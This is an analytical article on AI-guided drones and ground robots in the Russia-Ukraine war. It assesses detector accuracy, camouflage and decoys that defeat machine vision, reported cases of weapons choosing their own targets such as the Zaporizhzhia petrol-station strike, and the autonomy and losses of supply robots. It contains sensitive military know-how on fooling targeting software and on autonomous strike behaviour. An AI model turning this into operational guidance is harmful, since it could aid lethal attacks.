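Command posts have room for bigger computers. Ukraine's Delta battlefield system includes a video-analysis tool that helps operators find targets in incoming drone video, according to the Institute for the Study of War. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that Ukrainian AI detects Russian hardware in 2.2 seconds, but that figure doesn't measure how often the detections are correct. Analysing video at a command post requires a working video link, and it suits a low detection threshold because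 an operator sees the reports before anyone acts on them.

### Accounts from the front

In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale. Drones with machine vision could lock on to a target but could not independently tell targets apart. In footage from January 2024, a Russian Lancet-3 locked on to an armoured vehicle, then veered away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. The institute found videos of Lancets striking artillery and rocket launchers, but no videos of them attacking camouflaged targets. One Ukrainian manufacturer called the technology "raw" and said it worked only moderately well on front-line drones, which had trouble following moving targets.

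Parts of that assessment are now out of date. Six of seven companies passed Ukraine's 2026 trial against a moving vehicle, and AI-guided drones are in wide use. But the trial tested how well drones approach one known vehicle, not how well they search for military vehicles among other vehicles, and there is much less evidence on searching.

An officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that during tests at the front, drones with AI often overlooked targets that a sharp-eyed pilot could see. His unit had trained its models on plenty of footage of Russian tanks in fields, but they still missed "quite a lot of stuff". He expected this to improve with time. In the same article, Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, said that his model identifies Russian targets with over 80 percent certainty and that the next version would match the best drone pilots.

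Hipp illustrated the claim with pictures of vehicles that had percentages above them, up to 90 for some in the foreground and lower for those further back. These look like confidence scores, not a measured success rate. A detector could show 85 percent above every tank it found, yet miss half the tanks and also put 85 percent above a tractor. The claim may be true, but judging it would require knowing how many vehicles were in the test images, how many the model missed and how many false alarms it produced.

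A speaker quoted by Radio Svoboda, RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, in October 2026, however, was delighted that AI can spot a target a kilometre away and put a box around it when the pilot may not see it at all. He and the officer could both be right. Software examines every part of every frame and never gets tired, so it may pick up a small dark shape on an open road before a pilot does, but the pilot is better at noticing fresh tracks leading up to a bush. The two accounts also probably involve different cameras and software versions, and neither gives a count.

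### Paint, tyres and inflatable tanks

An opponent can create domain shift on purpose. Russian forces have put tyres on the wings of parked bombers since 2023. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that the tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to identify a plane. An analyst told Euromaidan Press that Russia also repainted aircraft after Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025.

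The striped trucks that appeared in May 2026 are based on the same idea. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, explains that enough distortion could keep a truck's score below the threshold for an attack. He adds that the stripes make sense only where no person is watching, since they make the truck much easier for a human to spot. They may have no effect on infrared cameras. No one has published a measurement of the effect, and one of the Russian bloggers who discussed the stripes doubted that they would work on modern algorithms, according to Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

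Ukraine can retrain its software, but Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas told RFE/RL that this would take thousands of images of striped trucks, and that Russia could then change the pattern. Newdick suggests that drones could learn to target the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. The researcher Branka Marijan warns in the Modern Ghana article that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may flag similar ones, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle. Similarly, De Cubber says that a model trained to recognise military buses should not classify school buses as military. Developers want a detector flexible enough to recognise a repainted army truck but strict enough to ignore a civilian one, and these aims conflict.

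Decoys cause false alarms instead of misses. *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg* (Brüggmann, 2026) reports that China supplies Russia with growing numbers of inflatable military models to attract Ukrainian drones. *Russia 'uses dummy soldiers' to fool Ukrainian drones* (Miller, 2026) reports that Russian troops have also put mannequins in trenches. In the earlier example, 100 decoys that the detector cannot tell from real vehicles would add 90 wrong reports to the existing 48, so only about a quarter of all reports would be correct.

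An inflatable decoy aircraft costs a few hundred dollars, while Ukraine spends thousands to hit one, according to *Aerei e carri armati gonfiabili comprati dalla Cina* (Martelli, 2026). A Hornet reportedly costs $6,000. The decoy's price advantage mostly disappears against a $500 FPV sortie, unless several drones attack the same decoy.

Decoys fool people as well as machines. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* describes dummy weapons that Russian troops leave in plain view near real, much better hidden ones. An experienced operator may be suspicious of a valuable launcher standing in the open, but a detector that scores only the launcher's appearance would give it a high score because it is so easy to see.

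Maurin, who now runs a company that makes decoys, expects them to occupy an automated system even when it rejects them, but he calls this a hypothesis, not an observed result. He also notes that a system trained on confirmed examples will label the fakes it recognises. However, a detector that has learned to reject inflatable tanks may also reject a real tank that resembles them.

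## Recorded attacks in which the weapon chose its target

If nobody checks a detector's reports before a strike, the weapon attacks whatever the detector misidentifies as a target. Radar-hunting weapons such as the Harpy have operated without such a check for decades. There are few public cases involving a camera and recognition software, and each lacks important evidence.

Part of the reason is technical. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) points out that a weapon with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video. A drone that explodes as intended destroys much of its computer, so investigators learn mostly from the ones that fail. To show that a weapon chose its target, they must establish that nobody was steering it, that its software could pick out objects rather than only fly to a stored position, and that the software did so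 in that attack.

### Libya, 2020

The earliest well-known case rests on a few lines in a 2021 report by the United Nations panel of experts on Libya. The panel described fighting in 2020, when forces of the Tripoli government pursued retreating troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. According to the panel, drones or autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter, hunted down and "remotely engaged" the troops and their convoys. The panel added that the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

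The panel did not state that a Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself in Libya, or that one had killed anyone. "Remotely engaged" could just as well describe an attack controlled by a pilot, and the manufacturer, STM, has said that an operator must approve an attack. The panel published no flight log or recovered software that would show how a target was selected. The passage is very weak evidence that the weapon chose a target in Libya, though it is decent evidence that the weapon was there.

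### Ten drones near Chasiv Yar

*New Scientist* reported on 10 June 2026 that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), a short notice of the article, describes the drones as "set to destroy anything in a given area". The article's source, the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten quadcopters flew to an area near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard software and attacked. The developers called this "Terminator mode".

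The quadcopters sent back no video. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, the Ukrainians checked the area afterwards with piloted drones and inferred from what they saw that the test had killed Russian soldiers.

A later flight can show that soldiers are dead, but not reliably what killed them. Chasiv Yar was among the most heavily fought-over towns on the front, and artillery and piloted drones were hitting the same ground. Footage from just before the test would help, but none is public. It is also unknown how many of the ten drones found a target, how many crashed, and what else they hit.

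Even a perfect result would be little evidence of target recognition. A drone set to destroy anything in an area does not need to tell a soldier from a medic or a working truck from a wreck, because hitting any of them counts as a success.

Kyiv has not confirmed the test, perhaps because Ukraine bans fully autonomous final targeting of people. Kokhanovskyy may have had a reason to speak, though his story could still be true. Officials at the same press conference indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, and a developer might gain from showing that the technology already works. One academic told *New Scientist* that the test must have shown the military value of keeping people in the loop, presumably inferring this from Ukraine's decision not to adopt the method. But the army could also have stopped for legal reasons, or because the software was poor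 in 2024.

The two-year delay means the list of public cases is probably incomplete. The test had supposedly taken place months before CSIS found, on evidence up to about the end of 2024, that autonomy was "not yet present on the battlefield".

### The V2U

Ukraine can study wreckage of Russia's V2U, a small fixed-wing attack drone. Euromaidan Press' *New Russian AI drones outsmart Ukraine's electronic warfare* (2025) describes a drone that matches it, with a good camera, a computer for recognising objects in video, and a large store of data. Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian presidential adviser, noted that the drones had appeared several times in groups of two to six. He took this as a sign that they coordinate with each other, though they may just have taken off together.

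The drone had a mobile-phone link that let people control it, but it could also attack without a person steering. The wreckage alone therefore can't show whether a person or the drone chose the target on a given flight.

The hardware also does not show when Russia began to use the software. Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) reports Beskrestnov's statement in September 2026 that Russia had started only that year to enable AI control on the V2U and on new versions of the Molniya, another small attack drone. If he is right, V2Us carried recognition computers for months before Russia used them to control an attack. As an example of attacks under AI control, he cited a series of V2U strikes on petrol stations in Kharkiv in May 2026.

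In the same interview, he said that Russian software can recognise a soldier by the presence of a weapon, according to the Russian state outlet RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026). This is technically plausible. The camera that Euromaidan Press describes produces a 14-megapixel image, roughly 4,300 pixels wide. With a 60-degree view, a one-metre rifle would cover about 37 pixels at 100 metres, provided the computer can process the image at full size. But detecting a rifle isn't enough to identify which side the person carrying it is on.

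Commentators told RT that Russia had been using such technology for a long time. Agreement between enemies is weaker evidence than usual here because both sides have a motive to talk up the Russian drones. RT can boast about them, and a Ukrainian adviser who warns that his country is behind may get it more money for research. There is no public count of V2U attacks under software control or of what they hit.

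### Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

The strongest evidence comes from an attack on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. A small Russian Molniya drone failed to get round a building near the station, crashed into a wall and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reconstructed the attack for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, using interviews with Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team.

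By their account, people programmed the drone to fly to that station, and it stayed on course by map matching. Close to the station, the software was meant to look for a type of object it had learned to recognise, most likely propane tanks, and steer into one. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute said the drone's makers had trained it in virtual reality. Simulated images are a cheap source of training data, but they add another difference between training and use.

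*NYT* (2026), a digest of the investigation written by the exiled Russian news site Meduza, lists the findings behind this account, each of which supports a different part of it.

| Finding | What it supports | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had cameras but no antennas, and a group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering by radio | A drone on a fibre-optic cable, or one flying to fixed coordinates, is also silent |
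| Each recovered drone held a small Nvidia computer | The drone could run recognition software | The same computer can handle navigation or terminal guidance |
| The computer held images of the terrain | The drone could navigate without satellites | Map matching needs no choice of target |
| The code listed types of object to recognise and attack | The software could choose an object by its class | The function may have been switched off on some flights |

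The recognition code is the crucial finding, because the other three would also be consistent with a drone that flies to a fixed point on a map. Investigators could read the code because the Russians had not encrypted the computer. However, only the Ukrainian officials' description of it is public.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Nvidia computer "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The computer is easier to verify than the code, since Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it was a Jetson Orin, but it is weaker evidence because Nvidia sells the module to students and start-ups for a few hundred dollars. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence also found one in a new Russian cruise missile in August.

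The reporters saw and photographed two drones that had failed to explode. Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. The reporters therefore independently checked similar drones, and the link to the fatal one depends on the investigators. That link is reasonable because before 6 July Ukraine had already found wreckage with a camera and a computer but no antenna. Ukrainian officials have an interest in portraying Russian weapons as reckless, but they have no obvious reason to invent a target list of propane tanks.

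Ukraine says these tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May 2026. Local air-defence officials say the drones have come in waves and aimed at petrol pumps, propane tanks and military recruitment centres. They don't know why Russia picked these targets. It may have chosen petrol stations for testing software because they stand still, look much alike and are easy to find on a map.

Nobody has published how many drones Russia launched in these tests, how many reached the chosen site or how many hit the right object. Some did not explode, and it isn't known whether bad fuses were the cause. In the one attack with a detailed public account, the drone missed, apparently because of poor flying rather than poor recognition. A pilot with working video would probably have seen the wall and might have made another approach.

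A more accurate drone might have done more harm, because an exploding propane tank at a petrol station can kill many people. Accuracy protects civilians only if the people who choose the type of target want to spare them.

Bondar described the attack as the first documented case in which a Russian drone with such a system killed civilians. Dubow (2026) suggests in *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone*, an opinion piece for The Moscow Times, that it may also be the first time Russia deployed a drone that chose targets and detonated on its own. Dubow's suggestion is doubtful if Beskrestnov is right about the V2U strikes in Kharkiv two months earlier.

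### Ukraine's tests in Crimea

Mykhailo Fedorov, who had recently lost his post as Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times in late July 2026 that Ukrainian forces were also testing, in Russian-occupied Crimea, weapons that select their own targets. Meduza adds that there were no reports of deaths from these attacks.

The former minister is a good source that the programme existed, because he oversaw it, and his admission is hard to reconcile with his country's official position. But the type of drone, the number of flights, the permitted targets and the results are not public, so the tests can't be compared with Russia's. Targeting is simpler in Crimea because there are no Ukrainian units on the ground to hit by mistake.

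### Kyiv, December 2026

On 2 December, Russian drones attacked Kyiv in daylight, killing 10 people and injuring 59, according to Heins (2026), in *'Center of Kyiv burning' as Russian drones kill 10*. One jet-powered drone came down at a car park beside the National Opera, across from the German embassy. The next day, another hit the roof of a shopping centre and killed at least four people. The deaths and damage are well documented, but it is much less clear what the drones' software was doing.

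Kryzhanivska's newsletter attributes the 2 December strikes to drones with an "autonomous guidance system", a phrase that could mean navigation alone. The Financial Times made a stronger claim, according to a Ukrainian-language summary by vlasti.net, *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами* (2026). The newspaper reported that Russia increasingly attacks Kyiv with drones that detect targets automatically, to get around jamming. Beskrestnov told the newspaper that when jamming affects such a drone, its standard program keeps it searching for a target until it runs out of fuel, while a different setting makes it strike wherever it is. In Stanovych's *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv* (2026), Beskrestnov also warns that electronic warfare can neither bring these drones down nor redirect them.

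"Searching for a target" may mean that the drone is looking for one building that matches a stored picture. In that case a planner chose the target, and the software has only failed to locate it. Or the drone may be looking for any object of a certain class, as the Zaporizhzhia drones apparently did. As recently as September, Beskrestnov called it "a question of time" before Russia's Shahed-type drones would use neural networks to identify targets, which implies that they were not yet doing so. Russia could have made the change in three months, especially as it already had the software on smaller drones.

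The onboard computer would help show whether a weapon could choose its own target. Molfar Intelligence Institute and the news site AIN (2026) found in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* that a cheap single-board computer is enough for visual navigation and for following an object that an operator has picked. The Susanin system on the Geran-4 and Geran-5 uses this kind of computer. Detecting and classifying targets requires a more powerful one, such as the Nvidia computer from Zaporizhzhia. The study cites Ukrainian intelligence reports of long-range Russian weapons that can search for and choose targets, but public accounts of the December strikes describe no computer that powerful in the wreckage and no readable list of target types.

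Laichter (2026), in *Inside the institution where Ukraine races to counter Russia's evolving drones*, reports that the magnetometer investigators recovered from a Geran in October was for navigation. Human steering could also explain the precise hits on Kyiv. Moroziuk (2026), in *'Very difficult to defeat'*, reports that Russia connects camera-equipped long-range drones through mesh networks, in which each drone relays the others' signals. An operator could watch the video and steer, as with an FPV drone. Jamming can throw off only a drone that depends on an outside signal, so the drones that lost their way over Kyiv were probably using satellites or a radio link for at least part of the flight.

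The places hit don't settle the question either, because a drone that lost its target and one sent deliberately to the government quarter could both end up beside the opera house. The analyst Rob Lee told the Financial Times that Russia had rarely attacked the centre by day before September, and he sees the change as a sign that Russia is more willing to take risks. Some of the damage also came from drones that Ukraine had shot down. For instance, debris probably damaged the British ambassador's residence in recent weeks.

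Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, said on 6 December that his forces were shooting down 80 percent of Russia's jet-powered drones (Fenbert, 2026, *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*). If that rate held for the 60 to 65 launched at Kyiv over 48 hours, about a dozen got through and some 50 fell as wreckage, in the city or on the way. An observer would struggle to tell from the craters alone which drones had chosen their own targets.

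### How far "fully autonomous" fits

The cases differ in how much people decided before launch and in how good the evidence is.

| Case | What people chose | What the software apparently chose | Evidence for the software's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya, 2020 | Unknown | Unknown | Very weak |
| Near Chasiv Yar, about 2024 | An area | Anything in it | Weak, from one developer |
| V2U, 2025–26 | Probably an area and types of target | An object | Fair for the ability, weak for any one attack |
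| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | One petrol station | An object within it | Fairly strong |
| Crimea, 2026 | Unknown | Targets of an unknown kind | An official's statement, without details |
| Kyiv, December 2026 | Probably a building or district | Possibly nothing | Weak |

"Fully autonomous" fits the Chasiv Yar test best, if it happened as Kokhanovskyy described. The Zaporizhzhia drone attack is much better documented, but the drone's software had much less to decide. Under the Pentagon's directive, the propane tanks at one named station might count as a "specific target group" that people had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. But that would be true only if the drone could not have attacked a similar tank next door, and no public evidence shows that it had such a limit. It seems fair to call it an autonomous weapon with a very small search area.

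These cases make it very likely that small, cheap drones can now fly to a place without a pilot, recognise a type of object and attack it. How often they succeed is unknown, because no case has a reported number of hits and only the Chasiv Yar test has a reported number of launches.

The published groups are also small, with two to ten drones each, a negligible fraction of the FPV drones that Ukraine alone uses in a month. Meduza notes that both armies had so far used machine vision at scale only to lock on to targets an operator had chosen. The computers are cheap enough that cost is unlikely to hold the technology back for long.

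Molfar and AIN argue that accuracy may not hold it back either, since large numbers of drones would make up for software that is wrong 25 percent of the time. That is roughly true for the attacker. Four drones that each have a 75 percent chance of picking the right object would hit it at least once 99.6 percent of the time, if their errors were independent and nothing else went wrong. But on average one of the four would hit something else, and if 400 drones were sent, 100 would.

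## Ground robots

All the identified weapons in those cases were aircraft. Armies also use ground robots heavily, but these are further from operating autonomously, mainly because off-road driving is harder to automate than flying. Robot Today's *Future Warfare*, an article on a trade site, ranks land as harder to automate than air or sea.

### Why driving is harder than flying

A drone flying at 50 metres has few obstacles to hit and can climb over most of them. A ground robot has to determine, metre by metre, whether the ground ahead will support it. Its camera is often less than a metre above the ground, so a ditch is nearly invisible until the robot has almost reached it.

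In an image from a camera at height *h*, a ditch of width *w* that starts at distance *d* spans a height proportional to *hw* ÷ *d*(*d* + *w*). The values in the table are for a camera 0.8 metres above the ground, a ditch one metre wide, and an image 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree view.

| Distance to the ditch | Height of the ditch in the image |
|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.6 pixels |
| 10 m | 2.3 pixels |
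| 5 m | 8.5 pixels |
| 2 m | 43 pixels |

From 50 metres directly above, the same camera would show the ditch about 6 pixels wide, including the bottom.

This limits how fast the robot can drive. Suppose its software takes half a second to react and its brakes slow it by 3 m/s every second. At 10 km/h it stops in under 3 metres, but at 30 km/h it needs about 16 metres, and at that distance the ditch appears only one pixel high. A laser scanner measures distance better than a camera, but it can't see over the edge either.

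Vegetation is a different problem because a scanner measures shape but not stiffness, so tall grass and a row of saplings can look much alike. The robot can't cross a meadow if its software treats all vegetation as solid, and it will eventually hit a stump if the software treats all vegetation as soft. Mud can look the same whether it is 5 or 50 centimetres deep, and ground that carried one robot may be too churned up for the next. Rubble shifts under a robot's weight, and an ordinary camera can't show a buried mine.

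Mistakes are also harder to undo on the ground, since a robot with a wheel in a ditch may stay there until another vehicle pulls it out.

### Steering from a distance

People therefore steer most ground robots by remote control, over radio, satellite or cable links. The robots' low speed makes this easier. *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) describes a rescue near Pokrovsk in March 2026, on a route that commanders considered too exposed and too heavily mined for an ordinary vehicle. A Bizon robot took 12 hours to make the round trip of about 24 km, an average of 2 km/h including stops. At that speed, a robot moves only about a metre during a two-second video delay. It can also stop and wait if the link drops, which a small drone usually can't do for long.

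Moving slowly also leaves a robot exposed for hours. An FPV drone covers 12 km in 12 minutes at 60 km/h. Russian forces hit the Bizon with an FPV drone during its 12-hour trip. The robot's operators briefly lost contact with it, but the wounded soldier survived.

Remote control used to work much worse. Russia tested the Uran-9, a tracked robot with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles, in Syria. In 2018 a researcher from a Russian defence ministry institute told a conference that operators had lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. Among low buildings they could control it from no more than 300 to 500 metres away, though they had expected a range of several kilometres. Parts of the running gear broke, and the cannon couldn't fire accurately on the move.

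Most of these faults had little to do with autonomy, since a robot that can't keep its tracks or its radio link working would fail with any software. According to The Insider, the experience in Syria informed later Russian models such as the Kuryer, a much smaller robot now used in Ukraine.

Ukraine has since tested more than 70 models of its own, including under jamming and far from the operator. War Room's *Artificial Intelligence’s Growing Role in Modern Warfare*, published by the US Army War College, reports that most exceeded expectations, which is encouraging, but gives no failure rate.

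### Four times as many missions in nine months

Ukrainian ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The defence ministry's monthly counts, listed in *НРК уперше виконали понад 30 тисяч логістичних та евакуаційних місій за місяць* (Укрінформ, 2026), rose every month and total about 171,000 over ten months. The ministry describes these as supply and evacuation missions.

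Russian FPV drones are the main reason for the growth. They have made the last stretch to the front too dangerous for trucks and ambulances, and Bidochko cites cases of soldiers having to walk up to 25 km to reach or leave their positions. Ukraine is also short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors at most 12 soldiers hold 5 to 10 km of front.

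A typical ground robot carries water, batteries and ammunition, although armed robots get most of the attention. In Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks are supply or evacuation and 2 percent are combat, according to Bidochko. The brigade's robots delivered 30 tons in January 2025 and were delivering 300 tons a month a year later.

The growth is too large, and matches reports from individual brigades too closely, to come only from better record-keeping, though that may explain some of it. Units earn points for logged missions, as they do for drone strikes, so they have a good reason to log every one.

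### How many missions fail

The ministry's figures can't show how reliable the robots are, because units log only successful missions. October's success rate would be about 90 percent if robots set out 35,000 times, but only about half if they set out 60,000 times. No public national figure shows which number of attempts is closer to the truth.

In August 2026, a robot commander in Ukraine's Khartiia corps said that ground robots near Kupiansk survived three or four missions, compared with 12 to 15 earlier (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"*). He blamed FPV drones and mines. If these averages include the mission on which the robot is lost, the risk of loss per mission has risen from about 7 or 8 percent to between 25 and 33 percent.

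InternetUA's *Понад 90% бойового маршруту на ШІ* (2026) also gives three to four missions for active sectors. Its figure comes from an interview with another Khartiia officer, or possibly the same one, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Such losses are probably not typical of the whole front. If every robot lasted only three or four missions, Ukraine would have lost roughly 8,000 to 10,500 of them in October. Even a country that builds tens of thousands of robots could hardly sustain such losses, so robots in quieter sectors must last considerably longer.

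The loss rate also differs from the failure rate, because a robot can deliver its ammunition and then hit a mine on the way back, or get stuck and return with its load undelivered. In an evacuation, however, a robot destroyed on the way back has failed its mission, because the wounded soldier is on board.

Individual cases show how heavy ground robot losses can be. Bidochko describes a Ukrainian soldier who was trapped near Russian positions for 33 days. Russian forces destroyed six robots sent to fetch him, and the seventh brought him back after a 64 km trip. CEPA's *Ukraine's Drone War Comes Down to Earth* describes roads to the city of Kostiantynivka as littered with robots ambushed on supply runs.

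Russia's losses are also high, but Ukrainian counts of them differ. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports more than 500 robots destroyed or knocked out in August alone. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) puts the claimed total for the year at more than 4,000 by late November. Yet the Ukrainian General Staff's tally for the whole war since 2022 was only 3,213. The difference may arise because the larger figure includes damaged robots, some of which Russian crews repaired and lost again. Neither count shows how many robots Russia sent out.

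### The 20 km drive near Kharkiv

In late November 2026, Ukrainian media reported that a supply robot had driven itself for almost 20 km. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sends AI-Powered Ground Robot on Autonomous Battlefield Mission in World First* credits the drive to the Lava regiment, a National Guard drone unit in the Khartiia corps, and describes it as "without human intervention".

That description is probably wrong. A month earlier, the same regiment had announced what appears to be the same drive. h.ua's *Наземний робот зі ШІ пройшов 93% маршруту на Харківському напрямку* (2026) reports that the robot drove 93 percent of a 20 km route by itself and an operator steered it for the other 1.4 km. The 18.6 km it drove by itself would explain both "nearly 20" and the 19 km in Militarnyi's *Ukrainian AI-Powered UGV Autonomously Travels 19 km During Logistics Mission* (2026).

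Another robot had driven the route first and scanned it with a laser to build a 3D model. The supply robot followed this model while its cameras looked for the road, its edges and any obstacles. The operator could adjust the path and speed. This left the crew free to watch for mines and Russian drones (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*).

The scan removes much of the difficulty, because it gives the software the location of ditches before the robot's own camera could show them, and it shows that at least one vehicle has got through. The robot still has to work out its position on the model and notice what has changed. The drive is good evidence that a robot can do this for many kilometres near the front, but much weaker evidence that one could find its own way across unscanned ground.

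Like the stored images drones use to navigate, a scan becomes outdated, and it won't show a mine laid overnight. Somebody also has to get the first robot through, and an opponent who notices repeated traffic on one route knows where to lay mines. The method still makes sense for supply runs, because crews often reuse the same route and one scan can serve many trips.

The operator took over for the remaining 7 percent, where the robot met dense vegetation, according to InternetUA. If jamming had cut the link at that point, the robot would probably have stopped there with its load. A robot that drives 93 percent of the way by itself can therefore still fail any mission on which the link is down when it needs the operator.

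The route was also unusually favourable. Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground-robot battalion, estimated that AI can currently drive only 20 to 30 percent of typical routes because of difficult terrain and barriers. His estimate deserves more weight than the headline because it comes from the unit that had just announced the success. h.ua calls the drive the regiment's first successful one, so earlier attempts may have failed.

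The claim to a world first is doubtful too. Tencore, a Ukrainian robot maker, claims the same distinction for a 17-hour drive under AI control (Katola, 2026, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route*). In an interview published on 11 November, the company had said only that its first combat mission, in the summer, was "maybe" the world's first. How often either system finishes without help matters more than which came first.

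### Off-road trials elsewhere

By 2005, vehicles could drive long distances without human help if the route was known and the ground was firm. That year, the US agency DARPA held a race across the Nevada desert for vehicles with no one on board or at the controls. Five of the 23 finished the 212 km course, and the winner averaged about 31 km/h. The year before, no vehicle had got further than 12 km. DARPA gave each team a detailed list of satellite-navigation points along the route, much of which followed dirt roads.

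DARPA's RACER programme, which began in 2021, is a harder test. Its aim is for vehicles to drive off-road about as fast as a person would, using software that assesses the ground mainly from the vehicle's own sensors. In the first trials, in the California desert in 2022, the vehicles completed more than 40 runs of about 3 km each and reached just under 32 km/h, according to DARPA. In Texas in late 2023, vehicles with nobody on board made more than 30 runs of 5 to 16 km, about 240 km in total, at up to 48 km/h. The Texas terrain included trees, bushes, rocks, ditches and creek crossings.

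RACER's results are well ahead of anything reported from Ukraine in speed and variety of terrain. But its vehicles carry far more sensors and computing power than an army would want to put on a robot that may last four missions. They also faced no mines or attacks.

DARPA's headline figures also leave out how often a person had to intervene, which matters more at the front than top speed does. If a robot needs help once every *D* kilometres on average, and at random, its chance of covering *L* kilometres without any is

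P = e^(−L/D)

| Average distance between interventions | Chance of driving 20 km without help |
|---|---|
| 5 km | 2% |
| 20 km | 37% |
| 50 km | 67% |
| 190 km | 90% |

The Kharkiv drive had one reported stretch of human control in 20 km. One drive is far too little to estimate an average, but if robots averaged one intervention every 20 km, only about one 20 km drive in three would need no help. To complete that distance without a link nine times in ten, a robot would have to average about 190 km between interventions. In practice, interventions cluster in difficult places, so choosing an easy route could help as much as better software.

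### The assault by 28 robots

In early November 2026, Russian Telegram channels reported that Ukraine's Third Army Corps had attacked positions near Lyman with 28 armed ground robots. According to the channels, as cited in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*, 18 robots carried two anti-tank launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight were meant to drive up to Russian positions and explode.

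No Ukrainian infantry took part, according to the Ukrainian news channel 24 Kanal. Russian sources say that FPV drones and air-dropped munitions stopped the robots. Russian channels have an obvious motive to report a victory and to exaggerate the size of the attack, so the figure of 28 robots is less certain than it looks. But footage of the battle exists, and Axe (2026), who is not a pro-Russian writer, also concludes in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the Russian drones won.

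The attack seems to have failed because drones spot anything that moves in the open, which is also why attacks by crewed vehicles often fail on this front. Removing the crew doesn't make a vehicle harder to hit, but no soldiers are lost when an assault fails, which 24 Kanal presents as the attack's main achievement.

Some Ukrainian units use heavy bomber drones to carry small explosive robots over the worst ground and drop them near the target, so the robots have less distance to drive. *How "Makar" is building the NC13 ground strike drone unit* (Tucha, 2026) lists this among the newest tactics of Operation Vivaldi, the autumn offensive by NC13's corps. NC13, the corps' strike-robot unit, reports more than 60 assault and special operations and 103 sabotage missions in nine months.

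The unit also claims to have saved 6,000 lives, but its commander, Mykola Zinkevych, says this is the number of people robots replaced. He says that destroying a dugout and its defenders would take up to eight soldiers, and that his unit sends two explosive robots instead. Most of the people replaced would presumably have survived, so the number of lives saved must be much smaller, though it could still be large.

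### Why robots need people to hold ground

Armed robots are better at attacking a position than at keeping it. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* describes robots with gun turrets that drive to a Russian dugout, destroy it and withdraw. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) reports that robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers in Operation Vivaldi, but that soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground.

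The best counterexample is a remotely controlled robot with a machine gun that held a position for 45 days in 2025. *'Not 300 but almost'* (Amir, 2026) describes it as holding the line "two days at a time". If crews had to bring it ammunition, charge its batteries or repair it every two days, they did so about 22 times. Holding the position without a soldier in it was a real achievement, but people still had to keep the robot working.

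Unlike infantry, a ground robot cannot dig out a stuck wheel or clear a jammed gun by itself, so a person or a second robot has to come to it. War Room cites the military analyst Michael Kofman's more general point that even advanced robots need people to repair, maintain and redeploy them.

Holding ground also involves decisions beyond finding targets. Somebody has to search a cellar, notice that an enemy soldier is trying to surrender, and guard him. Ukrainian robots have taken prisoners, but operators were watching the video. Some armed robots have software that helps operators spot people, but it doesn't make these decisions.

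These needs explain why robots save lives without saving much labour. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) finds that remotely operated robots do not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs, but that the operator survives when the robot is lost. RAND sees serious problems with using robots as infantry and fewer with using them for supply, evacuation and mine clearing.

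### Whether numbers make up for losses

Axe argues that the defeat near Lyman won't matter much, because Ukraine can replace the lost robots from a production run of tens of thousands and a later wave may succeed. The Strategist's *Better to use (and lose) robots than soldiers* (2026) argues more broadly that a country short of soldiers should accept heavy losses of machines.

This is convincing for supply and rescue, because each success is useful on its own. A crate of ammunition that arrives helps even if the next two don't. If each attempt to reach a trapped soldier has a one-in-four chance of success, seven independent attempts have an 87 percent chance of at least one success. Losing robots costs money, but sending people instead could add to the casualties.

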